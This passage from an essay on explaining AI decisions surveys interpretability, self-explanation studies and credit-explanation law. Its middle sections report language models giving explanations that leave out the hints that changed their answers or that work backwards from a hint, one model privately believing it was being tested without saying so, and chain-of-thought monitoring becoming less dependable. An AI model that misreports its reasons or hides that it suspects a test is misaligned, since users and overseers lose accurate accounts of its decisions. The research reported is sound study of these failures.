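Schut and colleagues taught with examples partly to avoid putting the concepts into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for such concepts, because familiar words encourage them to see human ideas in a machine. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found that a single number inside a network tracked whether a text was favourable, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new name,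 to remind people that the network's version of sentiment probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet worked out.

Familiar terms may describe a model least well in the parts that matter most to its performance. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

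Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long enough description in ordinary words may be able to express any machine concept, but say it would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house each time they mentioned one, and could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words would be convenient, but it does not establish the claim in their title that understanding is impossible without them.

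Their demonstration used Gemma, a Google language model. Such models represent each word as a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word and adjusted only its numbers. They wanted the word to mean "good" by Gemma's own scoring, so they had Gemma write and score several answers to each question, then trained the word on the best and worst. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely good in this sense, but refused on safety grounds when asked for one that was extremely not good. The refusal fits the low scores Gemma often gave its own refusals. Its scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for 50 answers meant to be good and 3.2 for 50 meant to be not good. The gap is modest, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4.

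In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, including flattering, wrong and single-sentence ones. On average, using the new word closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. They also asked Gemma what each word meant and had a stronger model condense its replies into a definition. Replacing the word with its definition closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. For a word that made Gemma say "like" more often, the definition closed only 32 per cent of the gap, compared with 103 per cent for the word itself.

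Gemma also offered synonyms, including "lack" for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Someone who knows this can predict and control the models' behaviour without understanding why "lack" should mean "brief".

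These experiments tested whether models respond to the words, but not whether people learn from them. People also already had the seven concepts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test, in which a person learns about a machine concept and then predicts whether it applies to new examples. The chess experiment came close to this but introduced no new words.

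The bank's staff could invent a word for an account that is new, has paper statements and belongs to a distant branch. The word would make it easier to discuss the combination and watch for it in other files, which would help them predict the model's refusals. But it would not help them understand why such an account should count against anyone.

### A sign in photographs of the eye

In one medical case, people learned to recognise a sign used by a machine through words they already knew. Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They can't normally tell from the photograph whether the patient is male or female, but neural networks can. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model, trained on 84,743 photographs, that correctly identified the patient's sex in 78.6 per cent of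 252 photographs from a separate clinic.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to turn this ability into something doctors could use. They trained their own network and examined pictures of what it responded to, including saliency maps. *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* (2023) reports that they drew from these pictures 14 testable hypotheses about the blood vessels and the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Statistical tests supported some of the hypotheses. According to *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), males had a darker area around the disc and generally more prominent vessels.

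Delavari and colleagues then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Afterwards they scored 2.63 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. The comparison with non-experts was made before the training, so it doesn't show whether the doctors improved because of the signs or because of practice. But ophthalmologists see the retinas of men and women throughout their careers without learning to tell them apart, so a little more practice is unlikely to explain so large a gain.

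The signs were less new than the doctors' surprise might suggest. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes how another group had told the sexes apart using measurements that specialists already knew, including the paths of the vessels, the shape of the disc and the colour around it. Given a man's photograph and a woman's, this method would correctly tell which was which about 78 per cent of the time. So the vocabulary already existed, but the doctors did not know which features to look at. The researchers chose the task because doctors couldn't do it and the right answers were known, not because anyone needs a photograph of the retina to find out a patient's sex.

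The network's saliency maps didn't have to be faithful for this to work. If a map had highlighted the wrong place, the statistical test would have rejected the resulting hypothesis. But a hypothesis that passes the test is true of eyes and may not describe what the network uses. The maps were therefore useful for discovery, but it remains open how useful they would be for predicting the network's behavior or finding its faults.

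Testing matters just as much when a discovery comes with a convincing mechanism. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate in medicine, quotes a warning about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors had good theoretical reasons to expect them to protect patients after a heart attack, but the drugs increased deaths.

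The grandmasters and the ophthalmologists could use unfamiliar grounds because they knew their fields well, which fits Chen and colleagues' theorem about the need for task knowledge.

### Proofs that a program has checked

In mathematics, people can even be entitled to accept a machine's reasons before anyone understands them. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that the speed of an idealised fluid can become infinite at a point, even when the outside force acting on it is smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours to find the proof and that another model spent 17 hours rewriting it in Lean.

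Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Every step of a proof in Lean must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a program checks that it does. A mathematician who trusts the checker can accept the theorem without following the proof or reading the almost five million messages that the agents exchanged while looking for it. The check provides *warrant*, meaning good enough grounds to believe the result. This warrant doesn't depend on the agents' motives, if they have any, or on whether their search resembled a mathematician's. Of the cases considered here, this is the only one in which normative reasons alone provide the justification.

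Mathematicians wanted this kind of justification for human proofs too. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) says that Tom Hales used formal checking to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, was correct. Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself that one of his own results was right. Both men understood their arguments very well but still wanted them formally checked.

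People must also check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. By 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown that speeds can become infinite in related equations for frictionless fluids if the outside force is irregular. Much of the remaining difficulty lay in making the force smooth. If someone had left the smoothness condition out of the Lean statement, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of an easier theorem.

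A proof can pass a program's check and still be nearly unreadable. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were using AI models to work on the same family of problems, had a Lean-checked proof for the frictionless equations by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". He also apologised for one of the papers they released, calling it "AI slop". Quanta Magazine expects mathematicians to need time to work out what the new proofs mean, although a program has already verified them.

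A remark by Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, suggests what mathematicians will look for. In earlier results the fluid was inside a container, and the walls might have caused the infinite speed. Without walls, he said, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". He was answering a contrastive question about what makes the difference. The checker treats every step alike, so it doesn't pick out such a factor. Mathematicians can already follow the broad strategy, which came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and builds a solution out of infinitely many layers. So a human-like presentation is still useful in mathematics, but its purpose is to help people understand the theorem and use its ideas elsewhere.

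### Why a loan refusal has no such checker

Lean can check whether a proof is valid because mathematicians can state a claim exactly and agree on the rules for deriving it. A program at the bank could also confirm that 0.81 is above the threshold of 0.50, or that the applicant has had four employers in two years. But no agreed rules lead from these facts to the conclusion that the bank should refuse her.

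The bank could write a rule to refuse anyone whose highest monthly pay was more than three times her lowest. The applicant's pay varies between 900 and 3,400 euros, a ratio of about 3.8, so a program could verify that the rule requires a refusal. But people could still disagree about the rule itself, which might be unfair to seasonal workers who save in good months. In mathematics, a Lean statement may also differ from the theorem people had in mind, but mathematicians can usually agree on whether the two match. People who agree on every fact about an applicant may still disagree about how much risk a bank should accept, or which facts it may hold against her.

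Outcomes are a poor substitute for a checker here. A chess player can play out AlphaZero's line, and a doctor can look up a patient's sex, but a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. It could find out about applicants like her by lending to a random sample of those it would normally refuse. Suppose 30 out of 100 borrowers with the odd combination of account details then failed to repay, compared with 8 out of 100 otherwise similar borrowers. The model would have found a real sign of risk that no underwriter knew, much as the network found signs of sex in the retina. The bank would still have to decide whether it may refuse someone because of where her branch is, and its own rules forbid that.

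## Language models' accounts of their own answers

AlphaZero's reasons for a move are hard to put into words, whereas language models produce fluent reasons when asked. Because these models learned to write from human text, their explanations of their own answers resemble human explanations by default, whether or not they describe how the model arrived at its answer.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of its own answer never describes how the answer was produced. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more text, one word at a time, without looking up the training data or the internal values that produced the answer. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. He gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court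 cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check them by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real.

This argument shows only that a self-explanation may be unrelated to the model's grounds for its answer. The second run takes in the original question and answer, and a language model's attention layers carry information forward from earlier words to later ones. Some trace of how the model reached its answer could therefore be available when it writes the explanation, and only experiments can show whether that trace affects the explanation.

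Sarkar sees a use for self-explanations even if they are not faithful. A model could warn users that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer for them to weigh.

### How a model added 36 and 59

The clearest case of a self-explanation that fails to describe how a model reached its answer involves a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave 36 + 59 to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and traced the internal steps that led to its answer, 95.

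The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated the sum at about 92 by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60. The other worked out the last digit from the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers also traced how the model computed the sum in this conversation and found the same two paths as before, so it had not switched to the school method.

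Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's explanation of its arithmetic can differ from the method it used. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written. It had to learn to do arithmetic without such explanations, and training rewarded any internal method that gave the right answer.

The explanation fully justifies the answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95. It is also partly faithful, because the model did use the sum of 6 and 9. But it would mislead someone looking for errors, who would expect mistakes in sums that need a carry. The model's actual method could also fail on 32 + 47, which doesn't need one. If its rough estimate were 73, the model would answer 69, the nearest number ending in 9, instead of 79.

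People also misdescribe their own reasoning, but researchers can check a model's account against its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a method from *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a substitute for some of the model's parts. It approximately reproduces what those parts compute, using 30 million features similar to those that Colin and colleagues tested in vision models.

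To see what a feature does in arithmetic, researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the sums for which the feature was active. They then drew a graph of how the features affected one another as the model produced its answer, removed the weak links, and grouped similar features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so its steps are only hypotheses about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested such hypotheses by suppressing or swapping features in the original. The features for "6 plus 9" were active in some unexpected places, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the correct year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the features with those for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

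The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They say that even in those cases it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic adds that a person needs several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The addition example therefore shows that a model can explain its answer as a person would when it reached that answer in a different way, but not how often this happens.

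Other traces suggest that the accuracy of a model's account varies from one question to the next. When Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its steps, and Anthropic found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When it had to compute the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Their method misses so much that they may have overlooked it. They found better evidence of a mismatch when they gave Claude a hint about the answer. It then sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the number in the hint. Readers could not have told these cases apart from the written steps alone.

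### Influences that models leave out

Most researchers use an easier test that does not require looking inside the model. They add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

In *Language models don't always say what they think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was option A, and in others, the user suggested a wrong answer. Such cues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues.

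In one example, the model had to judge whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the cue, it correctly chose "plausible" and explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When "implausible" was option A, the model chose it and explained that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football or golf. Both explanations discuss sport, as a person's would, but the answer depended on the order of the options.

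Reasoning models, despite their long chains of thought, also often fail to mention what changed their answers. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues asked two such models each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

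An explanation that omits the hint may still give a sound argument for the answer, especially if the hint was right. But it fails in the same way as the bank's letter, which cited unstable income and left out the branch's location.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests of this kind are becoming uninformative. More capable models fall for simple cues less often, which leaves fewer cases in which to check what a model discloses. The paper quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), in which the company said it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

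The most recent models may nevertheless leave more out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI report that reading the chain of thought is a less dependable way to catch problems in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result shows that these models conceal hints. But a model has to reveal some of its steps only when it needs to write them down to solve the problem.

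### Predicting a model from its explanation

Studies of hidden cues show that a self-explanation can leave out something important, but not whether what remains is informative. Mayne and colleagues set out to answer that question. They reason that if an explanation describes a model's reasons for an answer, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

Their test has four steps.

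1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same data, for instance a patient who differs only in age and cholesterol.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first model's answer and predicts what it will say about the similar case. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
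4. The first model answers the question about the similar case, and the researchers score both predictions.

Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives the benefit of the explanation. Mayne and colleagues then divide by the largest benefit that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, so the explanations removed 30 per cent of the errors. A score of 0 would mean that the explanations did not help, and a negative score would mean that they made the predictions less accurate.

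Earlier tests often inserted random words or had a language model edit the question, which can produce cases that make no sense, such as medically impossible patients. Mayne and colleagues instead used 7,000 pairs of real cases that differed in at most two features. The pairs came from seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one group of people or another. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as predictors.

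Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, with a normalised gain of between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. These gains are hard to reconcile with Sarkar's claim that self-explanations have no grounding in the model, unless the explanations help for some reason unrelated to the model that generated them.

Mayne and colleagues tested that possibility by replacing each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The outside model could explain the answer but had no access to what had gone on inside the original model. The table gives the normalised gain for three models from each family, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

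| Family of the model being predicted | Its own explanations | Another family's explanations | Share of the gain that outside explanations achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanations did better than an outside model's in every family, even when the outside model was stronger, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage might come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had a small advantage.

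The last column also supports a less favorable interpretation. About nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another capable model would have given for the same answer. Perhaps the models decide such cases on much the same grounds, so one model's reasons fit another's decisions. Or perhaps any sensible explanation makes the predictors less likely to expect a different answer when the case changes, which some of them did too readily. Either way, most of the explanations' usefulness is not specific to the model. In the loan example, an outsider could have supplied "unstable income" but not the account details, which were what the applicant needed to know.

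The benefit also varied by subject, averaging 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the men died in both versions, although its stated principle implied that it would drive on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

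Many people would accept the principle, which is why the explanation is so misleading. But a single pair of answers can't prove that the model favoured women, because each model answered each question only once and language models do not always give the same answer twice.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model. They also checked whether the models were mainly hiding social bias. On the income questions, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. This is a more innocent fault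 than concealment, but it is just as bad for a user who relies on the explanation.

Some prediction errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. To estimate how many, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer each question repeatedly, then calculated the gain for a predictor that always knew the most likely answer. This gain was 77.8 per cent for one of the Qwen 3 models, compared with 35.6 per cent using the model's explanations, and 91.0 per cent for one of the Gemma 3 models, compared with 34.9 per cent. Most of the shortfall was therefore due to the explanations or to how the predictors used them.

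Larger models did not always explain themselves better. The gain rose steadily with size across the six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly and that size matters little beyond a modest level.

The test measures something narrower than faithfulness as defined earlier, because predicting a model's answers doesn't require knowing how it computes them. If the task were two-digit addition, the predictors would already know every answer, and the explanation about carrying the 1 wouldn't change their predictions. Other measures may also give different results. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked language models' self-explanations by two published measures of faithfulness and found that the measures could disagree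 substantially.

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The questions had only two possible answers, and the models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons. An average gain is also little reassurance where one misleading explanation could do serious harm. The predictors were language models, so people might benefit more or less from the explanations. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that self-explanations help with prediction, but it is much weaker support for relying on a single explanation of a particular decision.

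### Asking a model to change its own answer

A model can also explain its answer in a way that is easy to check. If it calls a film review negative, a researcher can ask it to edit the review as little as possible so that it would call the result positive. This edit is called a *counterfactual self-explanation*. If the model changes "dull" to "engaging", the edit implies that "dull" mattered. The researcher can then give the edited review back to the model and see whether its answer changes.

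In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) used this method to measure faithfulness and resemblance separately. They tested ten small or medium-sized models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, where the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. People had already marked the words in each text that supported the right answer.

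Their measure of faithfulness is the share of edits that changed the model's answer. Their measure of resemblance is

overlap = edits to words that people marked / all edits

If a model changes five words and people had marked three of them, the overlap is 0.6.

Faithfulness and overlap both rose with the size of the model. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer 4 per cent of the time and the largest 89 per cent, while overlap rose from 33 to 50 per cent. Across all the models, faithfulness rose by about 12 percentage points and overlap by about 3 with each doubling in size. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions, and that this evidence is closer to what people use.

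The rise in faithfulness also has a simpler explanation. If an edit clearly turns a bad review into a good one, any competent model will change its answer, whichever words its original answer depended on. A larger model writes better edits and classifies them better, so it would score higher even if it could not identify the words its answers depended on. The researchers asked for small edits, which makes complete rewrites less likely, but they measured only how close each edit stayed to the original, not whether a smaller edit would have been enough.

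Changing the prompt separated the two measures more clearly. With the plain prompt, the model just edited the text. With the guided prompt, it first listed the words that had caused its answer and then changed only words from that list. The guided prompt raised the overlap in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The table gives the results for the three largest Qwen models.

| Model and task | Answer changed, plain | Answer changed, guided | Overlap, plain | Overlap, guided |
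|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, film reviews | 80.9% | 73.9% | 40.1% | 44.7% |
| 32 billion, film reviews | 92.0% | 82.4% | 42.5% | 60.2% |
| 72 billion, film reviews | 94.0% | 82.9% | 54.3% | 59.8% |
| 14 billion, sentence pairs | 84.4% | 83.8% | 46.6% | 53.3% |
| 32 billion, sentence pairs | 94.7% | 90.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |
| 72 billion, sentence pairs | 93.7% | 92.0% | 49.3% | 51.0% |

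In all six rows, the explanations became more human-like and less faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons first lowers faithfulness, but their results don't support this as a general rule. In 11 of the other 14 combinations, the guided version changed the model's answer more often than the plain version did. The results do show that a different prompt can make explanations look more human without making them more faithful.

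Larger models' explanations therefore tend to be both more human-like and more faithful than smaller models', but when two explanations come from the same model, the more human-like one may not be the more faithful. A bank choosing between language models might reasonably treat human-like explanations as a mildly good sign. An officer reading a single explanation could not, because the wording of the prompt might have produced the resemblance.

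Counterfactual explanations would also suit her better because she could test them. If a language model had refused the loan application and its explanation was that a steady salary would have changed the decision, she could add a steady salary to the file and run it again. If the score only fell from 0.81 to 0.79, the explanation would be false. She would have to check that nothing else in the file had changed, however. If the model altered the account details as well as the salary, the refusal would become an acceptance, and she might attribute this to the salary alone.

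### Turning internal activity into text

The tests so far compare a model's words with its behaviour. Researchers have also begun to translate a model's internal activity into words, without asking the model for its reasons.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study to put its internal state into words. At any point in a text, that state is a long list of numbers. The first copy receives the list and describes it in ordinary language. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, which favors descriptions that carry as much information about the internal state as possible.

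The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models the researchers tested. They could reveal, for instance, what the model had inferred about a user's occupation. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. An evaluator could not have learned this from the model's answers and would want to know it, since a model that detects a test may behave differently when it is not being tested.

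These descriptions also read like human explanations because a language model writes them. The training rewards text from which the second copy can recover the numbers, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in it explicitly rewards text that is understandable or true. The two copies could in principle come to use phrases in a sense that a reader would not expect. Gemma's use of "lack" to mean "brief" shows that a model can give an ordinary word an unexpected meaning. The researchers therefore checked their findings about Claude with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

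Another tool, the Jacobian lens, produces single words instead of sentences. It estimates which concepts a model represents partway through its computation, based on how small changes at that stage would affect later stages. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest measurements and filters out spurious words. This version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they caution that the result is preliminary.

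Such tools have changed the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. The team used to aim mainly to explain a network's mechanisms in full. Lindsey writes that it now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because models' written reasoning may become a less dependable guide to what they are doing. Anthropic already uses monitors that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey judges these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a tool describes an influence that the model did not disclose, investigators have something to look for, but they still have to change the prompt or the model's internal values to find out whether that influence affected the answer.

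## What the law requires of a stated reason

Lenders have had to give rejected applicants an explanation for decades, so legislators and judges had to decide what counts as an adequate reason long before language models existed. Their rules show what institutions accept as a reason when accepting it has consequences, though they can't establish whether a refusal is morally justified.

The three rules most relevant to a case like the invented loan refusal are Regulation B in the United States and, in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 86 of the AI Act. None of them requires the stated reason to be one that a person would have given.

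| Rule | Must the reason be the one that operated? | Must the person affected be able to understand it? | Must it be one a human decider would have given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Yes | In part: it must be specific, but its relevance may stay unclear | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably, though the text does not spell this out | Yes | No |

### The actual reasons for refusing credit

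Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues the detailed rules, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. A lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days, and must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot just write that she fell short of the minimum score or did not meet its internal standards.

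The official commentary, CFPB's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014), is stricter about accuracy than about clarity. The lender must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored and include every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car counted against him, the lender must tell him so, even if he can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that he moved too recently.

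The commentary also describes ways of choosing the principal reasons when a lender uses a scorecard that adds up points. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for his car, 25 for his debts and 40 for his time in his job, while those who just passed averaged 30, 38 and 45. He fell short by 20, 13 and 5 points, so the lender would list the car first and the debts second. This explanation is contrastive because it tells him where he scored lower than people the lender accepted.

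An American lender using the invented bank's model would have to cite the new account, the paper statements and the distant branch. It could not cite unstable income, which hardly affected the score. But the scorecard method fits this model badly, because none of the three details has points of its own, and a method that looked at one factor at a time might miss them all. The applicant could not tell from even a correct list that only the combination mattered. A letter with only that list would probably still be lawful, since the lender does not have to explain how a factor affected the decision.

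Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists common reasons for a lender to tick, including temporary or irregular employment. That box would closely match the underwriter's view of the applicant. According to an appendix to the regulation, however, ticking the closest reason on the form does not satisfy the duty if the lender actually used a different factor. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the CFPB considered the same shortcut for lenders that use AI, but the appendix does not depend on that circular.

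The Bureau withdrew its main guidance on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025. That guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), rejected the excuse that a model was too opaque to explain. It accompanied a May 2022 announcement that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if they rely on such algorithms (CFPB, 2022). Lenders lost an official reading of the law when the Bureau withdrew the circular, and they may infer that the agency is less interested in enforcing it. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it still applies, and a lender can't meet it without knowing which factors affected its model's decision.

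### A refused phone contract

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

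In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice decided what that phrase means. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit.

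Anyone who relied on this information would have predicted that the phone company would accept her. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency added nothing, and Vienna's city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already met its obligation. CK went back to court.

The second court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency would have to disclose: the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the result, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The court worried that without a way to check, any company could give false information and nobody would find out. It referred the case to the EU Court of Justice,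 which answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had first won.

The judges began with the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across the official versions. The Dutch text uses a word for useful, the Romanian a word for relevant, and the Spanish a word that stresses importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered the purpose of the information. A person can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so they concluded that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation".

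The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" rules out a reason that would have supported the refusal but played no part in it. If the agency's real assessment differed from the favourable score it had sent to CK, as the Vienna court suspected, the agency had to explain the difference.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The EU Court of Justice held that neither a complex mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. A printout of the invented bank's model would therefore fail the legal test despite being perfectly faithful. The company must still explain its system, however complex it is.

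The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. The invented bank could write, "With ordinary account details, your score would have been 0.34 and we would have accepted you. With a steady salary, it would have been 0.79 and we would still have refused." She would learn which facts mattered without seeing the model. But the bank's choice of changes could mislead her. It could truthfully write that it would have accepted her with both a steady salary and an ordinary account, which would leave her thinking that her income had counted. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty to explain the principles actually applied.

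The ruling left CK less able to check the explanation herself than the expert's list would have, and gave more of the checking to regulators and courts. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to data when that access would reveal one. The EU Court of Justice rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can therefore test whether the explanation is true, even if the person never sees the details.

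The judgment does not require the reason to resemble a person's, and the right to human intervention does not change this. Suppose the loan applicant contests her refusal and an underwriter confirms it because her income is unstable. He may be right, but his reason explains only his own decision. The bank would still have to explain the model's decision if she asked.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

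The GDPR rule covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. But a loan officer may use a score as one consideration among several, and Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover decisions of that kind also.

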